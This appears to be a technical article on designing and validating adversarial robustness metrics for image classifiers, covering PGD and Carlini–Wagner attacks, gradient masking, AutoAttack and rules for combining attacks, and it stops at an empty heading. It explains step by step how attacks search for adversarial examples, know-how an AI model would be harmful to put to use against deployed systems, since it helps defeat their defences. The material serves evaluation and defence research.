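# Robustness metrics that do not depend on a single attack: how to design them and validate them against several attacks

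## Why one attack gives an unreliable robustness score

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. An altered input that causes a failure is an adversarial example. A robustness metric quantifies robustness so that people can compare models or decide whether a defence (a change meant to make a model more robust) has worked. In most published work, researchers calculate the metric by running an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples, and counting how often it succeeds. The count depends on both the attack and the model, and it is hard to separate their effects afterwards.

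### Adversarial examples and threat models

Very small changes to an image can change the label a classifier gives it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label. They also attacked a much simpler model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of digits. Shifting the pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much.

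The simple model multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker moves every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction hurts the model, the total shifts by 0.25 × 784 × m, or 196m. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by only about 7m if the weights are similar in size. Random testing is therefore a poor measure of the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

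To say how large a change is, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns the whole set of pixel changes into one number. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The same alteration can be large in one norm and small in another, as these changes to an MNIST image show:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
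| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.25 | 784 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Every pixel by 1/255 | 784 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A budget of 0.25 is meaningful only with a specified norm.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Norms do not suit every case. For example, someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the file as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues admit that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined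 place to start because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Success rate, robust accuracy and minimum distortion

An input's minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly whatever an attacker does within a budget ε. These are the correctly classified inputs whose minimum distortion is larger than ε, so the minimum distortions of all correctly classified inputs would be enough to draw the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

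Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it depends heavily on what that goal is. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran a simple one-step attack on an MNIST classifier with no limit on the size of the change. It succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong digit counted, on 42% when the wrong digit was chosen at random, and on none when the target was the wrong digit that was hardest to reach. The denominator also matters. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack breaks 40% of those, robust accuracy is 54%, not the 60% given by subtracting the success rate from 100%.

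Nobody can check every possible change to an image, so researchers use an attack to represent whatever an attacker might do. The attack often becomes part of the metric's definition. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines robust accuracy as accuracy under one particular attack, projected gradient descent with a fixed step size.

### How two standard attacks search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most damaging image within a fixed budget. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with an L∞ budget, it works like this:

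1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, then return to step 2.

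Each step computes xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss)), where Π pulls the result back into the allowed set. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one such step, of size ε.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model predict a target class t. It minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where δ is the change and f stays above zero until the model scores class t at least as high as any other class. The constant c weights success against the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack never leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the attack overshoots the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

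The two attacks also use different loss functions. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The Carlini–Wagner loss is computed directly from the logits. In its untargeted form, it is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

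This hardly matters on most models. But suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a logit of 5 and the others 0. Then p is about 0.94, and the cross-entropy gradient is large enough for PGD to use. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision the same, but each wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. The computer stores p as exactly 1 and the gradient as exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to move in. The difference between the logits, however, grows from 5 to 500, and its gradient also grows 100-fold.

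Defensive distillation, an early defence, does almost exactly this. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, then drops the division when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, attacked a distilled MNIST model within an L∞ budget of 0.3. **Its accuracy was 97.1% under 30 steps of PGD, which would have placed it among the most robust digit classifiers, but 0.0% under 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss.**

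### A failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered image through the model and confirming that the answer is wrong and the change is within the budget. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example to find, or the attack may have missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

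For a metric this has an exact consequence. The smallest change that an attack finds can never be smaller than the true minimum distortion. Likewise, the images that an attack breaks are at most all the images that somebody could break. So, on the images tested,

- distortion found by an attack ≥ true minimum distortion
- accuracy left after an attack ≥ true robust accuracy

Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, but the result doesn't show how far the bound is above the true value. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this with ordinary test accuracy, which is an unbiased estimate that gets more precise with more test images. Accuracy under attack is biased in the model's favour, and a larger test set does not reduce this bias. They call the gap between the true risk and the risk measured with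 an attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

The bias differs between models, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. Uesato and colleagues compared two defences for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, scored 75% in its original style of evaluation, and adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, scored 47%. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10%. Athalye and colleagues used different attacks and got 9% for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training. These results suggest that the original scores ranked the two defences in the wrong order, although the 47% is also only an upper bound on robustness.

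Mądry and colleagues gave serious evidence for trusting PGD alone, but only on networks whose gradients are informative. They ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients, though they also wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. If the gradient is zero at every starting point, PGD makes no progress, however many restarts it uses.

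### Gradient masking

The distilled model is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example, which adds a step to a fragile network that rounds each input pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The network gives practically the same answers as before and is just as fragile, but PGD cannot move from its starting point.

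Gradient masking can also come from randomness inside the model, which makes the gradient differ on every run, or from very long chains of computation, in which gradients become extremely small or large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

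Gradient masking can occur unintentionally. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on one-step adversarial examples. It classified 71% of clean images correctly and 77% of images under the one-step attack, so the attack appeared to improve its accuracy. Under PGD its accuracy was 0%. Plots of the loss around the images show that it rises steeply close to the original image and then drops, so a single long step in the direction of the gradient goes past the region of high loss. Training had weakened the one-step attack without making the model robust. Even a model with no defence can mask its gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers that read marks on voting ballots, because the trained models were so confident that the calculation ran out of numerical precision.

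Switching from PGD to Carlini–Wagner would not solve the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the Carlini–Wagner loss also changes with the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They proposed a loss that divides one logit difference by another, which cancels the scale. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under a version of PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under a version with the new loss. That gap was extreme, but overestimated robustness was common. AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, lowered accuracy to more than ten points below the published figure for 13 of the 49 models in their main comparison.

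Most signs of masking involve a weaker attack beating a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion when a one-step attack outperforms a many-step one, or when an attack that uses no gradients outperforms one that does. An attack that can change an image by any amount should always succeed, since it could turn every image plain grey. Gomes found a published defence that still scored 4% against unlimited PGD, so PGD must have been failing.

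The absence of such traces is weaker evidence than people sometimes assume. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by trying small random changes, and found one type of model that masked its gradients. For several other types, SPSA did worse than PGD, which the paper treats as confirmation that they had no masking. But this result only shows that SPSA was the less successful attack. Both attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples.

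### Combining attacks, or measuring without them

One response is to run many attacks and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it. The combined score is always at least as close to the model's true robustness as the score from the best single attack. But it is still an upper bound, and adding attacks helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. For example, ten versions of PGD with the same loss would all have failed on the distilled model.

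The other response is to leave attacks out of the measurement. Weng and colleagues argued that scores from attacks mix the network's robustness with the attacker's skill. They proposed CLEVER, which uses gradients sampled around an input to estimate a distance within which no attack can succeed. Goodfellow's staircase was a counterexample to this score. Almost every gradient sampled on the staircase is zero, so CLEVER rates a fragile model as highly robust, for the same reason that PGD does. His example is artificial and does not show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that a score can avoid attacks and still share their weakness. Scores that rest on a proof do not have this flaw, but the proved distance may be far smaller than the true minimum distortion, so a low score may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak model.

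So both kinds of score can be wrong by an unknown amount, and both need to be checked against attacks that were not used to produce them. If a score implies that no adversarial example lies within 0.3 of an image, and an attack finds one at 0.1, the score is wrong about that image. If every attack fails, the score could still be wrong, and how strongly the result supports it depends on how strong and varied the attacks were.

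## Deciding what the metric should capture and which criteria it must meet

A score can be right or wrong only about the quantity it estimates, which statisticians call the estimand. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two estimands that are easily confused: whether any adversarial example exists within the budget, and whether one named attack finds any. Running the attack fully answers the second question, but a defender normally wants the answer to the first. The designer of a metric therefore has to choose the estimand before the attack, based on the decision the score will inform.

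### One budget or all of them

Let d(x) be the minimum distortion of input x, with d(x) = 0 if the model gets x wrong before anyone alters it. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

R(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

This suits a decision that comes with a budget, such as whether 60% of a model's answers survive any change of up to 4/255 per pixel, as a requirement demands. The budgets used in research rarely come from a requirement. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) checked 22 papers on robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences. Twelve gave results for a single budget, and Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reason for the values usually chosen.

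If nobody can name the budget, minimum distortion may be more useful:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here f is the model, δ is the change and y is the correct label. A defender can use the answer to see how much an attacker has to change an input, and which inputs need protection first. To summarize a whole model in one number, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance.

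These summaries can conflict. Suppose two models classify the same ten images. On model A, every image has a minimum distortion of 6/255. On model B, six images have a minimum distortion of 2/255 and the other four have 12/255.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 100% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 40% |
| Median minimum distortion | 6/255 | 2/255 |
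| Mean minimum distortion | 6/255 | 6/255 |

An author can make either model look far better by choosing the budget. Risse and colleagues give a similar example and prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

The ranking of real models also changes with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on a robust loss. Adversarial training had higher accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255 (62% against 57%), but lower accuracy at 4/255 (32% against 43%) and 8/255 (8% against 27%). These accuracies were measured under PGD, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to rank 20 defences for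 CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, at ten budgets each. Across the budgets, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under L∞.

This is limited evidence against the customary budgets. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order above the customary budget, so most of the reordering must have happened below it, where robust accuracy approaches accuracy on clean images.

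The curve of R(ε) over all budgets is useful when the author does not know the reader's budget, and producing it need not take much computation. An attack that minimises distortion produces one distance per image, and sorting these distances gives the curve. For attacks that work within a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. Each norm needs its own curve. The model that Scionis and colleagues ranked first of 20 under L∞ came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

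People still want one number, and the obvious candidate is the area under the curve. A single image contributes 1 at every budget below d(x) and 0 above it, so its area is d(x). The area under the whole curve is therefore the mean minimum distortion, which is why models A and B tie.

The same holds for the Defense Optimality Index, which Scionis and colleagues propose as a way to rank models without choosing a budget. They divide the area under a model's curve by the area for a hypothetical best model, whose distance for each image is the largest found on any model in the pool. Every model's curve reaches zero by the end of the range, so the index ranks models in the same order as the mean distance found. The index avoids choosing one budget by weighting all budgets equally, so an extra 1/255 counts as much at 30/255, where anyone can see the change, as at 3/255.

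### Weighting the curve by confidence

Robust accuracy treats an image as simply right or wrong. The adversarial hypervolume, which Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, introduced, also counts how confident the model remains. For one image, let F(z) be the lowest confidence that an attacker can force with a change of size z, with negative values set to 0. The hypervolume is

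AH = ∫₀^ε F(z) dz

and a model's score is the average over images. In one version, confidence is the probability of the correct class minus that of the likeliest wrong class, so F reaches zero exactly when the answer changes. If F counted as 1 whenever it was positive, the integral would be the area under the ordinary accuracy curve up to ε.

To calculate the metric, Guo and colleagues divide the budget into equal steps, ten in their main experiments. They attack the image at each step and record the remaining confidence, stopping when it turns negative. Then they multiply each step's width by the confidence at its end and add up the results. They intend the metric for choosing between defences with nearly equal robust accuracy, or for detecting small gains from weak defences.

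Including confidence in the score can change which model ranks higher. Under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, one model kept 72.4% accuracy and had a hypervolume of 0.70, while another kept only 60.3% but had a hypervolume of 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that lower confidence may reflect more cautious predictions, which could be a sign of greater robustness. If so, the score is hard to use, because a low value could mean either a fragile model or a cautious one.

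Their main results also use a different version of confidence, 1 + log p / log m, where p is the probability of the correct class and m is the number of classes. This is positive whenever p is above 1/m, even if the model's prediction is wrong. For example, if a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.6, the confidence is still 0.48.

### Random changes

All of these quantities concern the worst change that somebody could make. A manufacturer may instead need to know how often ordinary disturbances will cause an error. The failure probability for an input is

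P(f(x + δ) ≠ y), with δ drawn from a distribution ω

and probabilistic robustness is 1 minus this. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the case of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly fail on some inputs, so proving that a failure exists does not help the manufacturer decide whether to deploy it. Minimum distortion does not help much either, since it conveys little about how common the failures are.

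*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) adds a tolerance ρ and counts an input as robust if its failure probability is at most ρ. Lowering ρ moves the measure towards the worst case, but even at ρ = 0 it ignores failures that have zero probability under ω.

The two questions can have very different answers. In *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an undefended CIFAR-10 model kept the right answer under 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%. Both figures can be correct because adversarial examples can occupy a tiny part of the space around an image and still be easy to find with gradients.

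The answer also depends on the noise distribution ω, which is part of the definition, as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) explains. When Zhang and colleagues raised the size of the noise to 0.12, the same undefended model scored 47% with uniform noise, 31% with Gaussian and 30% with Laplace. A failure probability should therefore be reported with its distribution, just as a budget is reported with its norm.

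Rare failures need a better method than plain sampling. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. In outline:

1. Draw inputs from ω and score each by how close it is to failing, for instance by the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.
2. Keep the closest tenth, say, and note the level they have reached.
3. Replace the discarded inputs with copies of the kept ones, then alter all of them at random without letting any fall below that level.
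4. Repeat until the level reaches an actual failure, and multiply the shares kept at each stage.

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes about six stages. If the running product falls below a preset threshold, Webb and colleagues stop and treat the probability as zero. This conclusion is statistical and could be wrong if the samples missed a small region of failures.

### Repeated attempts

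An attack that involves chance may fail once and succeed on the next try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of K succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 0.98. This K comes from a comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises, in which a new attack on a language model had 392 attempts per request and its rival had one. The success rate for one attempt suits a defender who blocks people after their first attempt. If attackers can keep trying, the defender needs the rate for K attempts, with K taken from the threat model.

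Evaluators often wrongly assume that repeated attack runs are independent. Running a deterministic attack 392 times on a deterministic model produces the same result 392 times. Random restarts also add nothing when masked gradients make every restart fail.

The second is that p differs between inputs, so the formula has to be applied to each input before averaging. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 inputs and never on the other 80. The average p is 0.2, and putting that into the formula with K = 50 gives almost 100%, but the true share of inputs broken within 50 attempts is 20%. If every input had p = 0.2 instead, the one-attempt rate would be the same, but the true share would be almost 100%. Averaging p first can overstate the result but never understate it, because the formula is concave in p.

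### Eight criteria and how to test them

After fixing the estimand, a designer can ask whether a proposed score estimates it well. Each criterion below comes with a test that the score could fail.

| Criterion | Test that would show a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Known direction of error | Give the calculation more effort. A score meant as an upper bound must never rise. |
| Validity | Compare the score with exactly known answers, and with attacks that played no part in it. |
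| Repeatability | Recalculate with new random seeds and new samples of inputs. |
| Comparability across architectures | Build differently structured models with equal robustness and see whether their scores differ. |
| Independence from changes that leave behaviour unaltered | Rewrite a model without altering any of its answers and see whether the score moves. |
| Sensitivity to real differences | Score models that clearly differ in robustness and see whether the gap exceeds the noise. |
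| Visible failure | Sabotage the calculation, for instance by setting all gradients to zero, and see whether the output looks normal. |
| Affordable cost | Count the passes through the model at the effort needed for a settled result, and compare with the computing budget. |

### Keeping track of the direction of error

Accuracy under attack passes the first test if each extra search only adds to the successes already found. Scionis and colleagues use this to reject models early. They drop a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries per image (forward or backward passes through the model) lies below a rival's curve after 12,000, since further queries cannot raise the new model's curve.

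The shortcut is a sound way to predict the result of their full evaluation. It does not prove their conclusion that the rejected model is less robust, because the rival's curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further. A proof would need a lower bound for the rival that is above the rejected model's upper bound.

When a metric is calculated from several bounds, the direction of its error can become unknown, even if the direction is known for each bound. The Defense Optimality Index divides one upper bound by another, so more attack effort can raise or lower it. Under L0 on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised one model's index from 60.8% to 64.6% and lowered another's from 60.3% to 56.8%.

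The hypervolume has a similar problem. When PGD misses the worst change, the recorded confidence is too high. Using the confidence at the end of each budget step has the opposite effect and makes the area too low, because confidence falls as the budget grows. Guo and colleagues show that the second error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N steps, but they can treat the first error as negligible only by assuming that PGD always finds the lowest confidence.

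### Why a repeatable score can be wrong

Validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability, in the narrow statistical sense, is how little the score changes when the measurement is repeated. Chouldechova and colleagues draw the same distinction between systematic error and sampling variation.

Sampling variation is easy to calculate. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±1 point with 10,000. Rerunning the attack with other seeds shows a different source of variation, so a repeatability test needs both the confidence interval and the reruns. When two models are tested on the same images, the interval should be calculated for the difference in their robust accuracy. This interval is usually narrower than it would be if the models were tested on separate sets of images.

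Repeated runs and confidence intervals don't detect a systematic error. The distilled digit classifier from the previous section has 97.1% accuracy under PGD, but its true robust accuracy is zero. PGD stays at its random starting point whatever the seed, so repeated runs would agree closely. On 10,000 images, the confidence interval would run from about 96.8% to 97.4%. More seeds and more images would narrow this interval without bringing it closer to the true value.

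Testing a metric's validity requires a model for which the correct score is known. For a two-class linear model that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the minimum L∞ distortion is exactly |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|, ignoring the limits on pixel values. A score meant to estimate minimum distortion is faulty if it doesn't match this value. A match is only weak evidence of validity, because a linear model's gradients are informative everywhere. A harder test is to take a network that an attack has already broken, mask its gradients without changing its predictions, and check that the score still shows the network to be vulnerable.

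### A worked test: multiplying the logits by 100

Multiplying all logits by 100 can mask a model's gradients without changing any of its predictions, so its robust accuracy at every budget and its minimum distortions stay the same.

Softmax probabilities do change. Consider a two-class model and one image on which the correct logit leads by 2. Suppose that the worst change reduces this lead in a straight line, reaching zero exactly at the budget ε. For a lead of L, the correct class's probability minus the other's is tanh(L/2). The average of this over the budget, which is the hypervolume divided by ε, is

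∫₀¹ tanh(u) du = ln cosh 1 ≈ 0.43

After the multiplication, the lead runs from 200 down to zero, and the average is

(1/100) ∫₀¹⁰⁰ tanh(u) du = (ln cosh 100)/100 ≈ 0.99

Dividing the original logits by 100 instead gives about 0.005. The same image, with the same minimum distortion, can therefore score anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on a constant that doesn't change any of the model's decisions. This calculation assumes a perfect attack. With PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the vanishing gradient could raise the score further.

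The hypervolume's sensitivity to logit scale may be justified when a system uses the probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person. Multiplying the logits then changes the system's behaviour, so the score should change too. But the estimand is then the robustness of the whole system, including its uncertainty threshold, and the designer should measure how often an attacker gets a wrong answer past that threshold. If only the predicted class matters, the designer needs to put all models on a common logit scale before comparing them with a score that depends on that scale.

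Other rewrites of a network can change other scores while leaving every output the same. For example, in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero, one can double the weights and biases of one layer and halve the next layer's weights. This may change any score computed from the size of weights or internal activations.

### Comparing architectures and detecting differences

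A similar test works as a first check across architectures. The designer replaces each hidden unit with two identical copies and halves the weights leading out of them. The network is now wider but computes the same function, so its robustness score should not change. This test catches only crude dependence on size. To compare very different architectures, the designer also has to check that the score's errors are similar, because even a standard attack can overestimate robust accuracy by different amounts on different models. Under L2, AutoAttack reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 20.3%, while the 12,000-query ensemble of Scionis and colleagues reduced it to 15.5%. On one CIFAR-10 model, both reduced accuracy to 77.1%.

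Sensitivity is a separate criterion, and failure probabilities can lack it. Zhang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model on uniform random noise and another with a form of adversarial training. The models scored 99.12% and 99.27% under random changes of up to 0.03, but 0.0% and 48.4% under AutoAttack. The near-tie is useful to someone worried about random noise, but as a measure of adversarial robustness, the random-noise score would miss almost all of the difference between the models. Stretching the scale so that 99% becomes 0 would spread the numbers out but add no information, since it would magnify the measurement noise equally.

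Accuracy on clean images is a useful baseline and takes almost no extra work to measure. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) studied 39 image models from 12 groups, using 23 metrics of robustness to natural changes, such as blur or images from a new source. They trained a simple classifier to predict a model's group from its clean accuracy, and found that adding most of the robustness metrics improved the predictions only a little.

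A metric could pass that test by identifying a group through some quirk unrelated to robustness, and the study did not concern deliberate attacks. The comparison with clean accuracy is still worth copying, because a new score is not worth computing if it predicts the outcome of attacks no better than clean accuracy does.

### Making failures visible, and paying for the result

An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, so Carlini and colleagues advise extending the accuracy curve to budgets large enough for the attack to succeed on every image. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is broken, which a single accuracy figure at a small budget would not reveal. This check can miss a poor attack, because the attack may succeed on every image but only with distortions far larger than the minimum needed.

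Attack-free scores can lack even this warning. CLEVER, for example, gave Goodfellow's staircase a high score that looked ordinary. Comparing attacks with one another may not help either. Scionis and colleagues rate their ensembles by how close they come to the best result from a pool of attacks, all of which use gradients. The ratings are mostly above 99%, but they could stay just as high if a defence masked its gradients from every attack in the pool. Scionis and colleagues accept that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully.

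Compute limits how thoroughly anyone can run these checks. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds, so it takes longest on robust models. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image. Their largest ensemble has a fixed budget of 12,000 queries per image, or 12 million passes through each model for each norm on 1,000 images. Their smallest, with a budget of 4,000, uses 8 million fewer passes and ranked the models in the same order in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. This agreement does not show whether a different kind of attack would change the ranking.

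## Combining several attacks into one score

An evaluator who runs several attacks gets a grid of successes and failures, with one row per input and one column per attack. Different ways of turning the grid into a single score estimate different things.

### Three aggregation rules

Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly. Attack A fools it on inputs 1–4, attack B on inputs 3–5, and attack C on inputs 6 and 7. Robust accuracy is then 60% under A, 70% under B and 80% under C.

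| Rule | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over attacks | (60 + 70 + 80) / 3 | 70% |
| Strongest single attack | lowest of 60, 70 and 80 | 60% |
| Worst case per input | only inputs 8, 9 and 10 survive every attack | 30% |

The mean estimates accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines a version weighted by how often attackers use each attack, so the plain mean is right only if they use all of them equally often. The score for the strongest single attack applies to an attacker who must use the same attack on every input. The per-input worst case applies to an attacker who can run all the attacks on each input and keep whichever works, as a white-box attacker can on a private copy of the model. Robust accuracy allows any change within the budget, so the per-input worst case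 is the right way to estimate it.

The mean also fails the first criterion in the previous section, that more effort must never raise an upper bound. Adding an attack D that never succeeds raises the mean from 70% to 77.5% but doesn't change the other two scores. An author could therefore raise a model's mean score by adding weak attacks.

Readers cannot work out the per-input score from a table of separate accuracies. If attacks A, B and C succeed on 40%, 30% and 20% of the inputs, together they could break anywhere from 40%, if B and C succeed only where A does, to 90%, if no two attacks succeed on the same input. Evaluators therefore need to keep the result of every attack on every input. To estimate minimum distortion, they keep the distances instead and take the smallest one found for each input.

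The per-input rule can greatly overstate the damage from a single attempt when the model itself is random. If a model errs by chance on 5% of runs, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one error on 64% of inputs even if the attacks have no effect. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged each attack's results over five runs and then took the attack with the best average on each image.

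### AutoAttack's four components

When Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020, they found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and they blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence. AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune. It combines four attacks under the per-input rule:

| Component | How it searches | Failure it is meant to cover |
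| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself | a badly chosen step size |
| APGD-T | the same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores logit scale | gradients that vanish because the logits are large |
| FAB-T | looks for the nearest misclassified point, again for nine target classes | searches that stall while raising a loss inside a fixed budget |
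| Square | makes random changes to square patches, without gradients | gradients that are useless to an attacker |

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set points, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The number of steps is then the only free setting, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

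The loss that ignores logit scale is the difference of logits ratio. Its untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all three by 100 still gives −0.5. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted form needs four, so nobody can run APGD-T unchanged on a yes-or-no classifier.

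Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 deterministic models, and for eight of them the drop was over 30 percentage points. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack. In nine tests of six randomised models, accuracy was always lower than originally reported, and in seven of those tests the drop was more than 10 points. The smallest differences mean little, because some of the original figures came from only part of the test set.

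The components also failed badly on their own. On its worst model, APGD-CE left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB-T and just under 12 for APGD-T. Because of such failures, the aggregation rule can decide which of two models looks better. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with the means calculated from the four separate results:

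| | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | A 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 59.09% |
| APGD-T | 44.28% | 33.61% |
| FAB-T | 44.75% | 31.19% |
| Square | 53.10% | 64.22% |
| Mean over attacks | 46.72% | 47.03% |
| Strongest single attack | 44.28% | 31.19% |
| Worst case per input | 44.04% | 29.35% |

The mean puts the 2019 defence slightly ahead, although an attacker who can choose among the four attacks beats it far more often.

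### Why fixed settings matter

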